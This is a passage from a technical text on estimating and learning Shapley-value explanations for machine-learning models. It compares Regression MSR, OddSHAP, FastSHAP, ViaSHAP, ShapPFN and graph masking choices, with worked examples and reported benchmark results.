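even(S) = (v(S) + v(S')) / 2

odd(S) = (v(S) − v(S')) / 2

The value v(S) is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign between them.

Every player's Shapley value in the even part is zero. If player i joins coalition S in one joining order, then in the reverse order i joins the players who originally came after i. Those players are the complement of "S with i", and adding i to them gives the complement of S. The even part gives complements the same value, so i contributes even(S with i) − even(S) in the original order and even(S) − even(S with i) in the reverse. These contributions cancel, and every order has a reverse, so i's average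 contribution is zero. By linearity, the Shapley values of v are those of its odd part.

In the running example, the pairs of complements are:

| Coalition and complement | Values | Even part | Odd part |
|---|---|---|---|
| none and {1,2,3} | 0 and 10 | 5 | −5 and 5 |
| {1} and {2,3} | 4 and 6 | 5 | −1 and 1 |
| {2} and {1,3} | 0 and 4 | 2 | −2 and 2 |
| {3} and {1,2} | 0 and 4 | 2 | −2 and 2 |

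The odd part equals −5 + 4·z1 + 3·z2 + 3·z3, where z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 otherwise. It is linear, and its coefficients are the Shapley values. The linear regression's misfit comes entirely from the even part.

Paired sampling prevents that misfit from affecting the estimate. If the fitted function's error is a on the even part and b on the odd part, its errors on a coalition and its complement are a + b and a − b, and their squares sum to 2a² + 2b². The regression can minimise the two terms separately, so errors in the even part do not affect the fit of the odd part.

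The Fourier basis shows which groups belong to which part. Its term for a group T is 1 if an even number of T's members are present and −1 if an odd number are. Replacing a coalition with its complement reverses the term's sign if T has an odd number of members and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Any polynomial that includes all groups up to a given size can be rewritten in Fourier terms up to the same size. Adding pairs to a linear function, or groups of four to a polynomial with all groups of up to three, therefore adds only even terms.

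### Fitting trees and correcting what they miss

Decision trees can represent interactions without a list of player groups. A boosted-tree model adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. When the inputs are coalitions, each tree splits them repeatedly by conditions such as whether player 2 is present, and each leaf holds a number.

TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and co-authors, uses this structure to compute a tree model's Shapley values exactly. For trees fitted to coalitions, the calculation can go leaf by leaf. Suppose a coalition reaches a leaf with value c only if a particular players are present and b others are absent. In a joining order, a player who must be present adds c if the other a − 1 required players have already joined and none of the b excluded players has. The share is therefore

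c · (a − 1)! · b! / (a + b)!

A player who must be absent receives −c · a! · (b − 1)! / (a + b)!, and a player who may be either present or absent receives zero from that leaf. Each player's Shapley value for the model is the sum of these amounts over all leaves of all trees. If a leaf requires features 2 and 3 and has the value 6, each of the two features receives 6 · 1!/2! = 3.

These are the exact Shapley values of the trees, and they differ from those of the game wherever the trees fit badly. Even a fit to all 2^n coalitions doesn't guarantee the right answer, because trees lack the projection property of the polynomial regression. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, solve this problem with a correction. If f is the fitted function, linearity gives

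φ_i(v) = φ_i(f) + φ_i(v − f)

The method, Regression MSR, computes the first term exactly and estimates the second from the sampled coalitions. For each draw, it multiplies the residual v(S) − f(S) by S's weight in the Shapley formula for player i and divides by the probability of drawing S. The weight is positive if S contains i and negative if not. The correction for player i is the average of these results over the draws.

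Applying this average directly to v is equivalent to Covert and Lee's unbiased KernelSHAP, whose variance is high because it depends on the size of the coalition values. The variance of Regression MSR depends instead on the size of the residuals, so the trees do not have to be exact to be useful.

Trees fit their own training data too closely, so if the same coalitions are used for both fitting and correction, the residuals are too small and the correction falls short. Witter and colleagues therefore use cross-fitting. They divide the sample into ten parts, fit the trees to nine, compute the correction on the tenth, and average the results over all ten choices of the held-out part. This makes the estimates unbiased. Without cross-fitting, the method ran 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, but its error was typically 1.8 times as large.

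The method reduces to Leverage SHAP when a linear function replaces the trees and there is no cross-fitting, because the correction is then exactly zero. Any improvement over Leverage SHAP therefore has to come from the trees.

### Reported gains from Regression MSR

The main test used eight datasets with 12 to 101 features and 40 model runs per feature. The predictions came from neural networks for the smaller datasets and random forests for the larger ones. In their conference slides, *Estimating Shapley Values for Explainable AI via Richer Model Approximations*, Witter, Liu and Musco reported that, averaged over the datasets, the tree version's error was 6.5 times lower than Permutation SHAP's, 3.8 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 2.6 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. They reran the comparison in a revised version of the paper and obtained ratios of 11, 6.5 and 3.4.

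The revised ratios compare squared errors, so a ratio of 3.4 means the estimates were typically about 1.8 times closer to the true values. The averages depend mostly on the hardest problems. In the rerun, three of the eight datasets account for 94% of Leverage SHAP's average error. The tree version still had a lower average error than Leverage SHAP on every dataset except the real-estate data, where both errors were tiny.

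The advantage grows with the number of runs, because the trees need data to learn the interactions. With very few runs, the tree version was less accurate than KernelSHAP.

### Using trees to choose the polynomial terms

OddSHAP combines trees with polynomial regression. It has three steps:

1. Sample coalitions in complementary pairs.
2. Fit boosted trees to the values, and find the groups of three, five or more players, always an odd number, with the largest Fourier coefficients in the trees.
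3. Fit a regression with Fourier terms for the single players and the selected groups to the odd part, (v(S) − v(S'))/2, using one row per pair.

If β_T is the fitted coefficient for group T, the Shapley values are

φ_i = −2 · Σ_{odd-sized T containing i} β_T / |T|

In the running example, the single-player coefficients are −2, −1.5 and −1.5, which give Shapley values of 4, 3 and 3. The pair {2,3} has a coefficient of 1.5, but OddSHAP does not need to fit it.

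By default, the regression has one coefficient for every ten model runs. With 60 players and 6,000 runs, it fits 60 single-player terms and 540 groups, while there are 34,220 possible groups of three alone. With fewer than ten runs per player, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the trees' own Shapley values from TreeSHAP. Otherwise, the estimate is exact once the sample includes all coalitions, for the same reason as in PolySHAP. The trees only choose the terms, so a poor choice makes the estimate less accurate at a limited budget but does not bias it permanently.

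Fumagalli and colleagues compared the estimators using about 100 runs per player. The table gives each estimator's mean squared error divided by Leverage SHAP's, for five of their eight games.

| Estimator | Film reviews, 14 words | Images, 16 patches | Breast cancer, 30 features | Health survey, 79 features | Crime, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees alone | 4.7 | 1.3 | 13 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
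| Regression MSR | 0.40 | 0.29 | 9.4 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The correction in Regression MSR reduced the error of the trees in all five games, but on the breast-cancer data the corrected estimates were still far less accurate than Leverage SHAP's. Witter and colleagues had instead found that Regression MSR had a third of Leverage SHAP's error on that dataset at 40 runs per feature. The two tests used different models, removal rules and tree software, so neither ranking is certain to hold on a new problem.

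OddSHAP's large gains all come from tabular games in which the explained model was itself made of boosted trees. Fitted trees may have found the interactions in such a model more easily. On the neural networks for text and images, Regression MSR was slightly better than OddSHAP, and both methods had smaller gains. There is little evidence for neural networks with 30 or more players, because researchers cannot compute the exact Shapley values for comparison.

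The accuracy of a competing method by Zhou and co-authors depends heavily on the type of model. The method uses a fixed set of coalitions and assumes that no interaction involves five or more players. Its error was less than a sixth of OddSHAP's on the breast-cancer model, but about 35 times OddSHAP's on the film-review model. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute such failures to large interactions in neural networks.

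With 10,000 runs and about 1,000 terms, OddSHAP's error was at most a sixth of Leverage SHAP's, but using many more terms led to overfitting. The number of terms rises with the number of runs, so the time to solve the regression grows with the cube of the number of runs. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of terms when the number of runs is large.

### Estimating pairwise effects

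All these estimators return one share per player. A user may also want to know which features act together, such as income and debts in a credit model. The Shapley interaction index extends the Shapley value to groups. For players i and j, it averages the quantity

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

over coalitions S of the other players. Every size of S has the same total weight, as in the Shapley value. The quantity is positive when the two players add more together than separately. In the running example, the index is 6 for features 2 and 3 and zero for the other pairs.

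The index also counts larger interactions that contain the pair. It equals the sum of m(T)/(|T| − 1) over all groups T that contain both players. For the three-feature model 12·x1·x2·x3, every pair has a Möbius term of zero but an interaction index of 6. The three Shapley values of 4 and the three pair indices of 6 add up to 30, but the prediction is 12, so together they do not divide the prediction among features and pairs.

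The values of another index, Faith-SHAP, do add up to the total. Fumagalli and colleagues show that these values are the coefficients of PolySHAP with all groups up to the chosen size. For the same model and groups up to pairs, each feature has a coefficient of −2 and each pair has 6, and all the coefficients together sum to 12. The coefficients can be read this way only if the fit includes every pair. The earlier fit with only {1,2} gave that pair a coefficient of 3 even though its members do not interact.

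Fumagalli and co-authors introduced KernelSHAP-IQ in 2024 to estimate the Shapley interaction index by weighted regression. It first fits the single-player terms, as KernelSHAP does, and then fits the pairs to the residuals with a second set of weights. The shapiq package includes it. With 30 players there are 435 pairs, so estimating the interactions takes many more model runs than estimating the Shapley values alone.

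OddSHAP is unsuitable for estimating the pairwise index because it discards the even part of the game, which is the only part the index depends on. The odd part's contributions cancel between complementary choices of S.

### Choosing an estimator

The best choice depends on the number of players, the number of model runs and the type of model. These limits are approximate, since they come from a small set of test games:

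| Players and model runs | Suitable estimator |
|---|---|
| Up to 12 players, all coalitions affordable | Exact calculation |
| More players, fewer than about 40 runs per player | Leverage SHAP or paired KernelSHAP |
| 13 to 16 players, tree model, about 2,000 runs | PolySHAP with groups of three |
| 13 to 16 players, neural network, about 100 runs per player | Regression MSR |
| 30 or more players, 40 to 100 runs per player | Leverage SHAP, or Regression MSR if the trees fit well |
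| 30 or more players, more than 100 runs per player | OddSHAP |
| Pairwise effects wanted | KernelSHAP-IQ |

To check whether the trees fit well, the user can hold out some sampled coalitions and compare how closely the trees and a linear function predict their values. Cross-fitted Regression MSR already produces the held-out residuals for the trees. If the trees do no better than the linear function, Leverage SHAP is the simpler choice.

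The extra computation is usually small compared with running the model. Fumagalli and colleagues found negligible differences in running time between PolySHAP and Regression MSR for a large image model. When a model runs almost instantly, evaluating more coalitions for paired KernelSHAP may reduce the error with less computation than fitting a larger regression.

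## Training a network to output Shapley values and to predict from them

KernelSHAP and its refinements solve a regression from scratch for every prediction. A bank that explains a million credit decisions with 500 coalitions each needs 500 million model runs. A neural network can instead learn to compute the shares from the input, using the regression's squared error as its training loss. After training, it returns the shares for a new applicant in one run.

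### FastSHAP

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train an explainer, a second network that takes the same input as the model and outputs one share per feature and class. Its loss is the average, over training inputs x and coalitions S, of

( v_x(S) − v_x(no players) − Σ_{i in S} φ_i(x) )²

Here v_x is the game for input x, and φ_i(x) is the explainer's output for feature i. Each coalition's probability is proportional to its Shapley kernel weight. Training requires the model's outputs on these coalitions but no known Shapley values. A few dozen coalitions per input are enough because the explainer also learns from similar inputs.

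For the running example, f = 4·x1 + 6·x2·x3 with a baseline of zeros, the explainer has to learn the function (4·x1, 3·x2·x3, 3·x2·x3). At (1, 1, 1) this gives 4, 3 and 3, as before. At (2, 1, 3) it gives 8, 9 and 9, which add up to the prediction of 26.

The loss cannot reach zero when features interact. At (1, 1, 1), the exact shares leave an average squared residual of 6 over the six inner coalitions. The remaining loss is harmless in FastSHAP because the explained model does not change during training. For each input, the loss is the KernelSHAP regression, and the Shapley values are its only solution with the correct total. A sufficiently flexible explainer with enough data and perfect optimisation would therefore return the exact Shapley values.

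The shares also have to add up to the right total. Jethani and colleagues subtract the sum of the outputs from this total and add an equal part of the difference to each output. They prove that this correction never increases the distance to the true Shapley values. It also turns the best unconstrained fit into the exact Shapley values, so correcting a perfectly trained explainer afterwards would be enough. In practice, applying the correction during training too improved the results. On census data, the mean distance to the true values was 0.050 with no correction, 0.041 with correction only after training, and 0.023 with correction both during and after training.

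Sampling several coalitions per input and pairing each with its complement also improved accuracy. For tabular data, Jethani and colleagues used 32 to 64 coalitions per input. Their default game uses a surrogate network to implement the conditional removal rule, but the method works with any removal rule.

### What FastSHAP saves and where it errs

Jethani and colleagues measured accuracy against KernelSHAP estimates run to convergence. On three datasets with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per prediction to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Paired KernelSHAP needed 250 to 1,000 runs, and paired permutation sampling needed 200 to 500.

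Training a network to output Shapley values saves time only if the network explains enough predictions to make up for the training time. For 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, FastSHAP took 2.4 seconds and KernelSHAP took 454 minutes. But FastSHAP first needed 694 minutes of training, so it saved time only after about 1,500 images. On Imagenette, a smaller collection of larger photographs, training took 146 minutes, and FastSHAP saved time after about 135 images.

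FastSHAP's accuracy is fixed once training ends. A KernelSHAP user can sample more coalitions to improve the Shapley value estimates for an important prediction, but rerunning FastSHAP's trained explainer returns the same estimates. The explainer also gives no standard error, and it may be less accurate on inputs unlike those in the training data. A user can check its accuracy by running KernelSHAP to convergence on a few dozen predictions, including unusual ones, and comparing the results.

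For images, the true Shapley values required too much computation, so Jethani and colleagues removed or kept the highest-ranked regions and measured how often the classification stayed the same. Removing FastSHAP's top regions changed the classification more often than removing those of any other method. When only the top regions were kept, KernelSHAP on the same surrogate did better than FastSHAP, scoring 0.86 on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.78. The image version of FastSHAP omitted the correction to the total, so its shares need not add up to the prediction.

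### ViaSHAP

FastSHAP needs an existing model to explain. ViaSHAP, by Alkhatib and colleagues, combines the model and the explainer in a single network, which outputs one number φ_i(x) per feature and class. Adding up a class's numbers over all features gives the score for that class, and a link function such as softmax can turn the scores into probabilities.

Adding up the outputs does not by itself make them Shapley values. A network could put the whole score into the first output and leave the others at zero. ViaSHAP's training loss discourages this with a second term:

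prediction loss + β · average over S of ( V(x_S) − V(b) − Σ_{i in S} φ_i(x) )²

V(x) is the sum of the network's outputs for input x, and x_S is x with the features outside S set to their baseline values b. The second term, weighted by β, is the Shapley loss, which is the FastSHAP loss with the network's own predictions as the game.

One training step works as follows:

1. Run the network on a training input x, add up the outputs, and compute the prediction loss from the true label.
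2. Draw a coalition S with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel.
3. Set the absent features to their baseline values, run the same network again, and add up its outputs to get V(x_S).
4. Run the network on the baseline to get V(b).
5. Add up the outputs from step 1 that belong to S, subtract this sum from V(x_S) − V(b), and square the result.
6. Multiply the square by β, add the prediction loss, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the total.

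In the running example, suppose the network returns 4, 3 and 3 for the input (1, 1, 1), and the coalition is {2}. The altered input is (0, 1, 0), for which the correct prediction is 0. If the network predicts 0 for both this input and the baseline, the squared error is (0 − 0 − 3)² = 9.

### The output at the baseline

ViaSHAP's outputs add up to V(x), while Shapley values add up to V(x) − V(b), so the totals agree only if V(b), the network's prediction at the baseline, is zero. The Shapley loss pushes V(b) towards zero. When the input is the baseline itself, replacing its features with baseline values changes nothing, so every coalition has the value V(b) and the squared error is zero only if every output is zero.

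A softmax classifier that gives every class a score of zero predicts equal probabilities. If the baseline is the average applicant and 95% of applicants repay their loans, a predicted repayment probability of 50% is a poor fit. Predicting a price of zero for an average house would be even worse.

Alkhatib and colleagues therefore offer a variant that adds a learned offset δ to the sum. The offset cancels in V(x_S) − V(b), so the Shapley loss no longer forces the baseline prediction to zero, and only the prediction loss trains δ. On 25 datasets, the variant did not differ significantly from the default in accuracy or explanation quality. All 25 were classification tasks, 19 of them with imbalanced data, so the test does not cover regression, where the offset is likely to matter most.

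### The proof that the outputs are exact

Alkhatib and colleagues prove that a network at the global minimum of the Shapley loss outputs the exact Shapley values of its own predictions. They take this minimum to be zero, so that for every coalition

V(x_S) − V(b) = Σ_{i in S} φ_i(x)

They then derive three properties:

- Efficiency holds because the prediction is the sum of the outputs.
- For the null-player property, they subtract the equation for S from the equation for S with i. The right side becomes φ_i(x). If feature i never changes the prediction, the left side is zero, so its share is zero.
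- Consistency follows from the same subtraction. The share φ_i(x) equals feature i's marginal contribution to every coalition, so it cannot be smaller in a model where all those contributions are at least as large.

The proof ends by citing Young's uniqueness theorem but omits the symmetry condition. The conclusion still holds because the Shapley value is an average of feature i's marginal contributions, so if they all equal φ_i(x), the Shapley value does too.

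Alkhatib and colleagues also claim that if the loss is a small nonzero value ε², the share of an unused feature is at most 2ε. The bound assumes that no coalition has a squared residual above ε², but the loss is an average in which rare coalitions have little weight. With ten features, any particular coalition of five makes up about 0.03% of the draws, so its residual can be as large as 60ε.

The assumption of zero loss is a more serious limitation. For the coalition that contains only feature i, the equation becomes φ_i(x) = V(x_{i}) − V(b). The right side depends only on feature i. A network with zero Shapley loss is therefore a sum of one function per feature, with no interactions between features, which statisticians call a generalised additive model. The theorem is correct, but it covers only models whose Shapley values are easy to compute anyway, by changing one feature at a time from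 the baseline.

### Pressure towards an additive model

Alkhatib and colleagues do not discuss this consequence, so this argument is based on the form of their loss. A FastSHAP explainer cannot change the model, so it cannot reduce the residuals that interactions cause. A ViaSHAP network produces both the shares and the game, so training can reduce the loss by removing interactions from the predictions.

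Suppose the training data for the running example contain each of the eight inputs of zeros and ones equally often, and the prediction loss is the squared error.

| Network's prediction | Prediction loss | Shapley loss | Total with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4·x1 + 6·x2·x3 | 0 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 3.25·x1 + 2.25·x2 + 2.25·x3 | 2.81 | 0 | 2.81 |

Both networks output the exact Shapley values of their own predictions. The network in the first row predicts perfectly, but it has a Shapley loss of 6 on the two inputs where x2 and x3 are both 1. The additive network has a much lower total loss, although it predicts 7.75 instead of 10 for the input (1, 1, 1). The accurate network would have the lower total loss only if β were below about 1.9.

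Training can remove interactions in this way only if it adjusts the network to change V(x_S) as well as the shares. The paper's algorithm takes the gradient of the whole loss and has no step that holds V(x_S) constant. But the text describes the predictor as a black box at each training step, which suggests that V(x_S) is a fixed target. Users can check the *ViaSHAP* code repository, which includes sample notebooks, to see whether the code detaches V(x_S) before computing the gradient.

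If V(x_S) and V(b) are fixed targets, interactions can remain. The prediction loss depends only on the sum of the outputs, so its gradient is the same for every output. Training settles when the gradient of the Shapley loss is equal and opposite. The weighted residuals then have the same sum for every player, which is the condition that identifies the Shapley values in the regression. If the output at the baseline is zero, the shares are exact even though the loss is not zero.

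But the Shapley loss still distorts the prediction. In the running example, suppose the network predicts correctly on all the partial inputs and β is 10. For the input (1, 1, 1), the two pushes balance when the outputs are 3.12, 2.12 and 2.12. These are the exact Shapley values for a prediction of 7.35, but the correct prediction is 10.

The published results do not show how additive the trained networks are. Alkhatib and colleagues plotted the training losses for six datasets, and in five the Shapley loss multiplied by β quickly fell below the classification loss. A nearly additive network would behave this way, but so would one with small outputs. A more direct check is to compute the residuals V(x_S) − V(b) − Σ φ_i(x) on a few hundred coalitions and compare them with the spread of the V(x_S). If the residuals are close to zero, the network has almost no interactions between features.

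### Predictive accuracy on 25 datasets

Alkhatib and colleagues tested ViaSHAP on 25 public datasets with 5 to 220 features and 2 to 100 classes. They used four networks:

- a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which applies a learned curve to each connection instead of multiplying by a weight
- a KAN that builds its curves from different functions
- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard fully connected network, with the same layer sizes
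- a wider MLP with as many parameters as the first KAN

All four used β = 10 and 32 coalitions per input. The experiments compared them with random forests, the boosted-tree method XGBoost and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, and ran every method with default settings. The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, adapted for more than two classes.

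The first KAN had the best average rank, followed by the second KAN and then XGBoost. At the 5% level, neither KAN differed significantly from XGBoost or random forests, while the first KAN was significantly better than TabNet and both MLPs. With only 25 datasets, the lack of a significant difference does not establish that the methods are equally good. The test also does not show how ViaSHAP compares with a well-tuned XGBoost model, which practitioners would normally use.

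They also trained the first KAN without the Shapley loss. The table compares the two versions with XGBoost on six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Features | ViaSHAP | Same KAN, no Shapley loss | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 14 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.928 |
| Electricity prices | 8 | 0.930 | 0.924 | 0.973 |
| Customer churn | 19 | 0.854 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Theorem proving | 51 | 0.822 | 0.805 | 0.858 |
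| Indian Pines | 220 | 0.985 | 0.935 | 0.987 |
| PC2 | 36 | 0.827 | 0.458 | 0.646 |

The Shapley loss raised the AUC on 15 of the 25 datasets and lowered it on 6, a significant difference. Most of the changes were below 0.01. The largest gain was on PC2, where the ordinary KAN did worse than chance.

The Shapley loss may help because it trains the network on incomplete inputs and discourages complicated interactions, both of which can reduce overfitting. Any pressure towards additivity did not noticeably harm accuracy in these tests, and it does not explain why ViaSHAP trailed XGBoost on the electricity data, since the KAN without the Shapley loss did slightly worse than ViaSHAP there.

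### Agreement with converged KernelSHAP

To test the explanations, Alkhatib and colleagues ran unbiased KernelSHAP on each trained ViaSHAP network until the estimates converged. They compared these estimates with the network's own shares using cosine similarity, which ignores the overall scale of the shares, and Spearman correlation, which compares only their ranking. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement.

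With the default settings, the first KAN's average cosine similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.97 across the datasets. The four networks did not differ significantly on this measure, but the smaller MLP ranked the features significantly less accurately than the others.

Removing the link function improved the agreement considerably. The cosine similarity then exceeded 0.94 on 21 of the 25 datasets, and the lowest was 0.68, on Indian Pines, which has 220 features. One reason for the improvement is that, with a link function, the network's outputs add up to the score before the link, while KernelSHAP can be dividing up the probability after it.

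Users may have to give up some accuracy for this agreement. The AUC was higher with the link function on 14 datasets and lower on 9. On PC2, it was 0.827 with the link function and 0.659 without it. The paper's account of the significance test is contradictory, since it rejects the hypothesis of no difference and then concludes that the link function has no significant influence. The AUC ranking against XGBoost comes from networks with a link function, not from the networks without one that gave the best explanations.

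### ViaSHAP compared with FastSHAP

Alkhatib and colleagues also trained FastSHAP to explain the KAN without a link function, and compared both sets of shares with converged KernelSHAP. They measured the agreement with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and negative when the estimates are worse than giving every feature the average share.

| Dataset | Training rows | ViaSHAP | FastSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
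| Census income | 43,957 | 0.952 | 0.853 |
| Electricity prices | 36,249 | 0.993 | 0.914 |
| Jannis | 53,588 | 0.722 | 0.776 |
| Satellite | 2,805 | 0.873 | 0.126 |
| Theorem proving | 3,915 | 0.429 | 0.367 |
| Indian Pines | 5,852 | 0.333 | −0.615 |

ViaSHAP had the higher R² on 21 of the 25 datasets. The six datasets with the lowest FastSHAP scores all had fewer than 7,500 training rows, so part of ViaSHAP's advantage may come from needing less data. ViaSHAP also had an advantage because the explained model was its own network, which training had already adjusted to fit its shares. The comparison therefore does not show that FastSHAP would explain an ordinary model badly.

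For images, they trained three standard architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10, with four coalitions per image. The AUC was between 0.960 and 0.983. They then removed the half of each image that the explanation ranked highest. ResNet18's accuracy fell to 0.61 with ViaSHAP's ranking and to 0.76 with FastSHAP's. When they kept only the top half instead, accuracy was 0.99 with ViaSHAP's ranking and 0.95 with FastSHAP's. The other two networks showed the same pattern. These results support the ranking of image regions, but they do not measure how close the shares are to the true Shapley values.

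### Training settings and running time

The weight β had the largest effect on the explanations. As it increased, the shares came closer to the KernelSHAP values and training took longer to converge. The AUC hardly changed until β reached about 200, beyond which the networks stopped learning properly. Better agreement at high β can mean that the network has learned the shares more accurately, or that its predictions have become more additive and so easier to divide.

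The number of coalitions mattered much less. Alkhatib and colleagues tried powers of two from 1 to 128 and found that one coalition per input could be enough. Each input occurs many times during training, usually with a different coalition, so the network is still trained on a wide range of them. Processing 1,000 rows of census data took 0.007 seconds without the Shapley loss and 0.029 seconds with 32 coalitions per row.

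After training, the KAN predicted and explained 1,000 census rows in 0.003 seconds, while KernelSHAP took 57 seconds to explain them. On Indian Pines, KernelSHAP took about 12 hours. These comparisons leave out ViaSHAP's extra training time, which is small compared with 12 hours.

All the results above use the baseline removal rule. Networks trained with the marginal rule instead had a lower AUC on 13 of 14 datasets. On data about aircraft elevators, the AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.875 and the cosine similarity from 0.997 to 0.497. Alkhatib and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possible cause is the missing offset, because under the marginal rule the Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, and that average is generally not zero.

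### HarsanyiNet

ViaSHAP uses a loss to push its outputs toward Shapley values. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) instead builds their computation into the network's architecture. Its units represent Harsanyi interactions, another name for a game's Möbius terms. The units in every layer connect to the output, and their contributions add up to the prediction.

In the running example, one unit could represent feature 1 alone and another could represent features 2 and 3 together. Dividing each unit's value equally among its features gives the Shapley values.

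A single run of the network therefore produces both the prediction and its exact Shapley values, without sampling coalitions or relying on a small Shapley loss. The network can also keep interactions between features, since it has separate units for them. However, the values are guaranteed to be exact only for networks with this structure, while ViaSHAP can use almost any network once its last layer is changed to output one number per feature and class.

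### ShapPFN

ViaSHAP requires training a new network for every dataset. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) applies ViaSHAP's loss to a network that can work with new tables without further training. A tabular foundation model learns from many synthetic tables how to predict one column from the others. Given a new table with some labelled rows, it predicts the labels of the remaining rows.

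The ShapPFN model adds two output parts to an existing small model called nanoTabPFN. One part returns a base score for the whole table, and the other returns a contribution for each feature and class. The prediction is the base score plus the contributions.

The Shapley loss again compares the prediction on each coalition with the sum of its features' contributions, but it uses the marginal removal rule. For each coalition, Sena and Azevedo fill in the absent features from a few randomly chosen rows, average the resulting predictions and weight the squared error by the Shapley kernel. They trained ShapPFN on 256,000 synthetic tables with two to five features and at most 200 rows each.

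ShapPFN's average AUC on a standard collection of classification datasets was 0.848, the same as nanoTabPFN's. Random forests scored 0.851, and TabPFN v2, a larger foundation model, scored 0.872. ShapPFN scored 0.837 when trained without the Shapley loss, but the results table doesn't include the spread across training runs, so a difference this small may be due to chance.

The Shapley loss had a much larger effect on the explanations. On 14 datasets with few features, the R² against KernelSHAP was 0.963 with the loss and 0.179 without it. Both versions predict by adding up contributions, so this comparison shows that such contributions can be far from Shapley values when training doesn't make them match. It also shows that a network can learn accurate shares under the marginal rule, at least when it has a base term. Sena and Azevedo did not run KernelSHAP on datasets with many features because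 of the computation required, so the quality of ShapPFN's explanations on those datasets is unknown.

The network took an average of 0.06 seconds to explain 50 rows, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. The typical speed-up was about 1,400 times, which is less than the ratio of these averages because a few very slow datasets raise the KernelSHAP average.

Increasing the weight of the Shapley loss made ShapPFN less accurate. On the eight datasets that Sena and Azevedo used for tuning, the AUC was 0.829 with a weight of 1, 0.798 with a weight of 10 and 0.777 with a weight of 50. The cosine similarity to KernelSHAP was 0.979 with weights of 1 and 10, but fell to 0.890 with a weight of 50. The loss of accuracy is consistent with the Shapley loss suppressing useful interactions, although a heavily weighted second loss can also interfere with learning in other ways.

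### Choosing between a trained explainer and a post hoc estimate

For a model already in use, the choice of method depends largely on how many explanations a team needs. Paired KernelSHAP or another sampling method suits a few hundred, since it needs no training and can provide standard errors. FastSHAP is worthwhile for thousands of explanations, or when each one is needed immediately, as long as the team has enough training data. For tree models, the exact TreeSHAP algorithm is usually better.

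ViaSHAP is an option only when the team can still choose the model. It suits applications that need an explanation with every prediction, such as a website that scores loan applications while the customer waits. To find out how much the built-in explanations reduce accuracy, the team should compare ViaSHAP with the same network trained without the Shapley loss and with a tuned XGBoost model. It should also compare the shares with converged KernelSHAP values on held-out data, since low values of β can leave large errors.

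If the residuals show that the trained ViaSHAP network is almost additive, a generalised additive model would be simpler. The additive model's shares under the baseline rule are exact, and users can plot its function for each feature. If the task depends on strong interactions, HarsanyiNet or an ordinary network with post hoc estimates avoids ViaSHAP's training, which discourages those interactions.

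ShapPFN is most useful for exploring small tables with few features, when a researcher wants predictions and explanations without training a model. For a final analysis, the researcher could use a more accurate model such as TabPFN v2 and wait for KernelSHAP to explain the predictions that matter.

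## Choosing players and masks on a graph

Removing a node from a graph can cut the paths through which other nodes affect the prediction, whereas removing a feature from a table row leaves the other features in place. The removal rule, which graph researchers call a mask, therefore determines how much credit a node gets for connecting others. An analyst has to choose which GNN prediction to explain, then the players, then the mask.

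### The prediction and the players

For a node prediction, only nodes in the target's receptive field can receive a share, and the target usually stays in every coalition. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, never mask the target node or, for a link prediction, either end of the link. For a graph prediction, every node can be a player.

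The players depend on what the analyst wants to know:

- Nodes, to find out which atoms or papers mattered.
- Edges, to find out which bonds or citations mattered.
- The features of one node, with the rest of the graph fixed. No path is cut in this case, so the game is the same as for a table row.
- Groups of nodes, such as the atoms of a known chemical group.

Grouping reduces the number of coalitions. A molecule of 30 atoms has about a billion coalitions, but if a chemist divides it into six groups, there are 64. But a group's share can differ from the sum of its members' shares. In the model 12·x1·x2·x3, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros, each feature has a share of 4. If features 1 and 2 form one player, that player's share is 6, while their separate shares add up to 8.

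### Four masks on a three-node path

Suppose nodes A, B and C form a path, A–B–C, and have one feature each, a, b and c, all equal to 1. Each layer of a simple GNN adds the neighbours' numbers to each node's own. After two layers, A's number is 2a + 2b + c = 5. C's feature counts once because its only route to A is through B. A's own feature counts twice because it can stay at A or go to B and back.

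The table shows what happens when B is absent and the baseline is 0. The last two columns give the graph predictions from a readout that sums or averages the three nodes' final numbers.

| Mask for B | Prediction for A | Graph, sum | Graph, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, B present | 5 | 17 | 5.67 |
| feature set to the baseline, edges kept | 3 | 10 | 3.33 |
| B isolated, feature set to the baseline | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
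| both edges deleted, features kept | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| induced subgraph (only A and C remain) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With the baseline mask, B still forwards messages, so masking C as well lowers the prediction for A from 3 to 2. With the other three masks, no message from C can reach A once B is masked, so the prediction for A is 1 with or without C. These three masks differ only in their predictions for the whole graph, because an isolated node still enters the readout.

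The Shapley values for the node prediction differ accordingly. A stays present throughout, so B and C are the players.

| Present besides A | Baseline mask | Isolation or induced subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| B and C | 5 | 5 |
| Shares of B and C | 2 and 1 | 3.5 and 0.5 |

B's larger share is made up of 2 for its own feature, 1 for returning A's message and 0.5 for forwarding C's message. If the players are the two edges instead, A–B receives 3.5 and B–C receives 0.5. The baseline mask therefore suits questions about the information a node holds, while the other masks also credit the node's position in the graph.

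### Graphs unlike the training data

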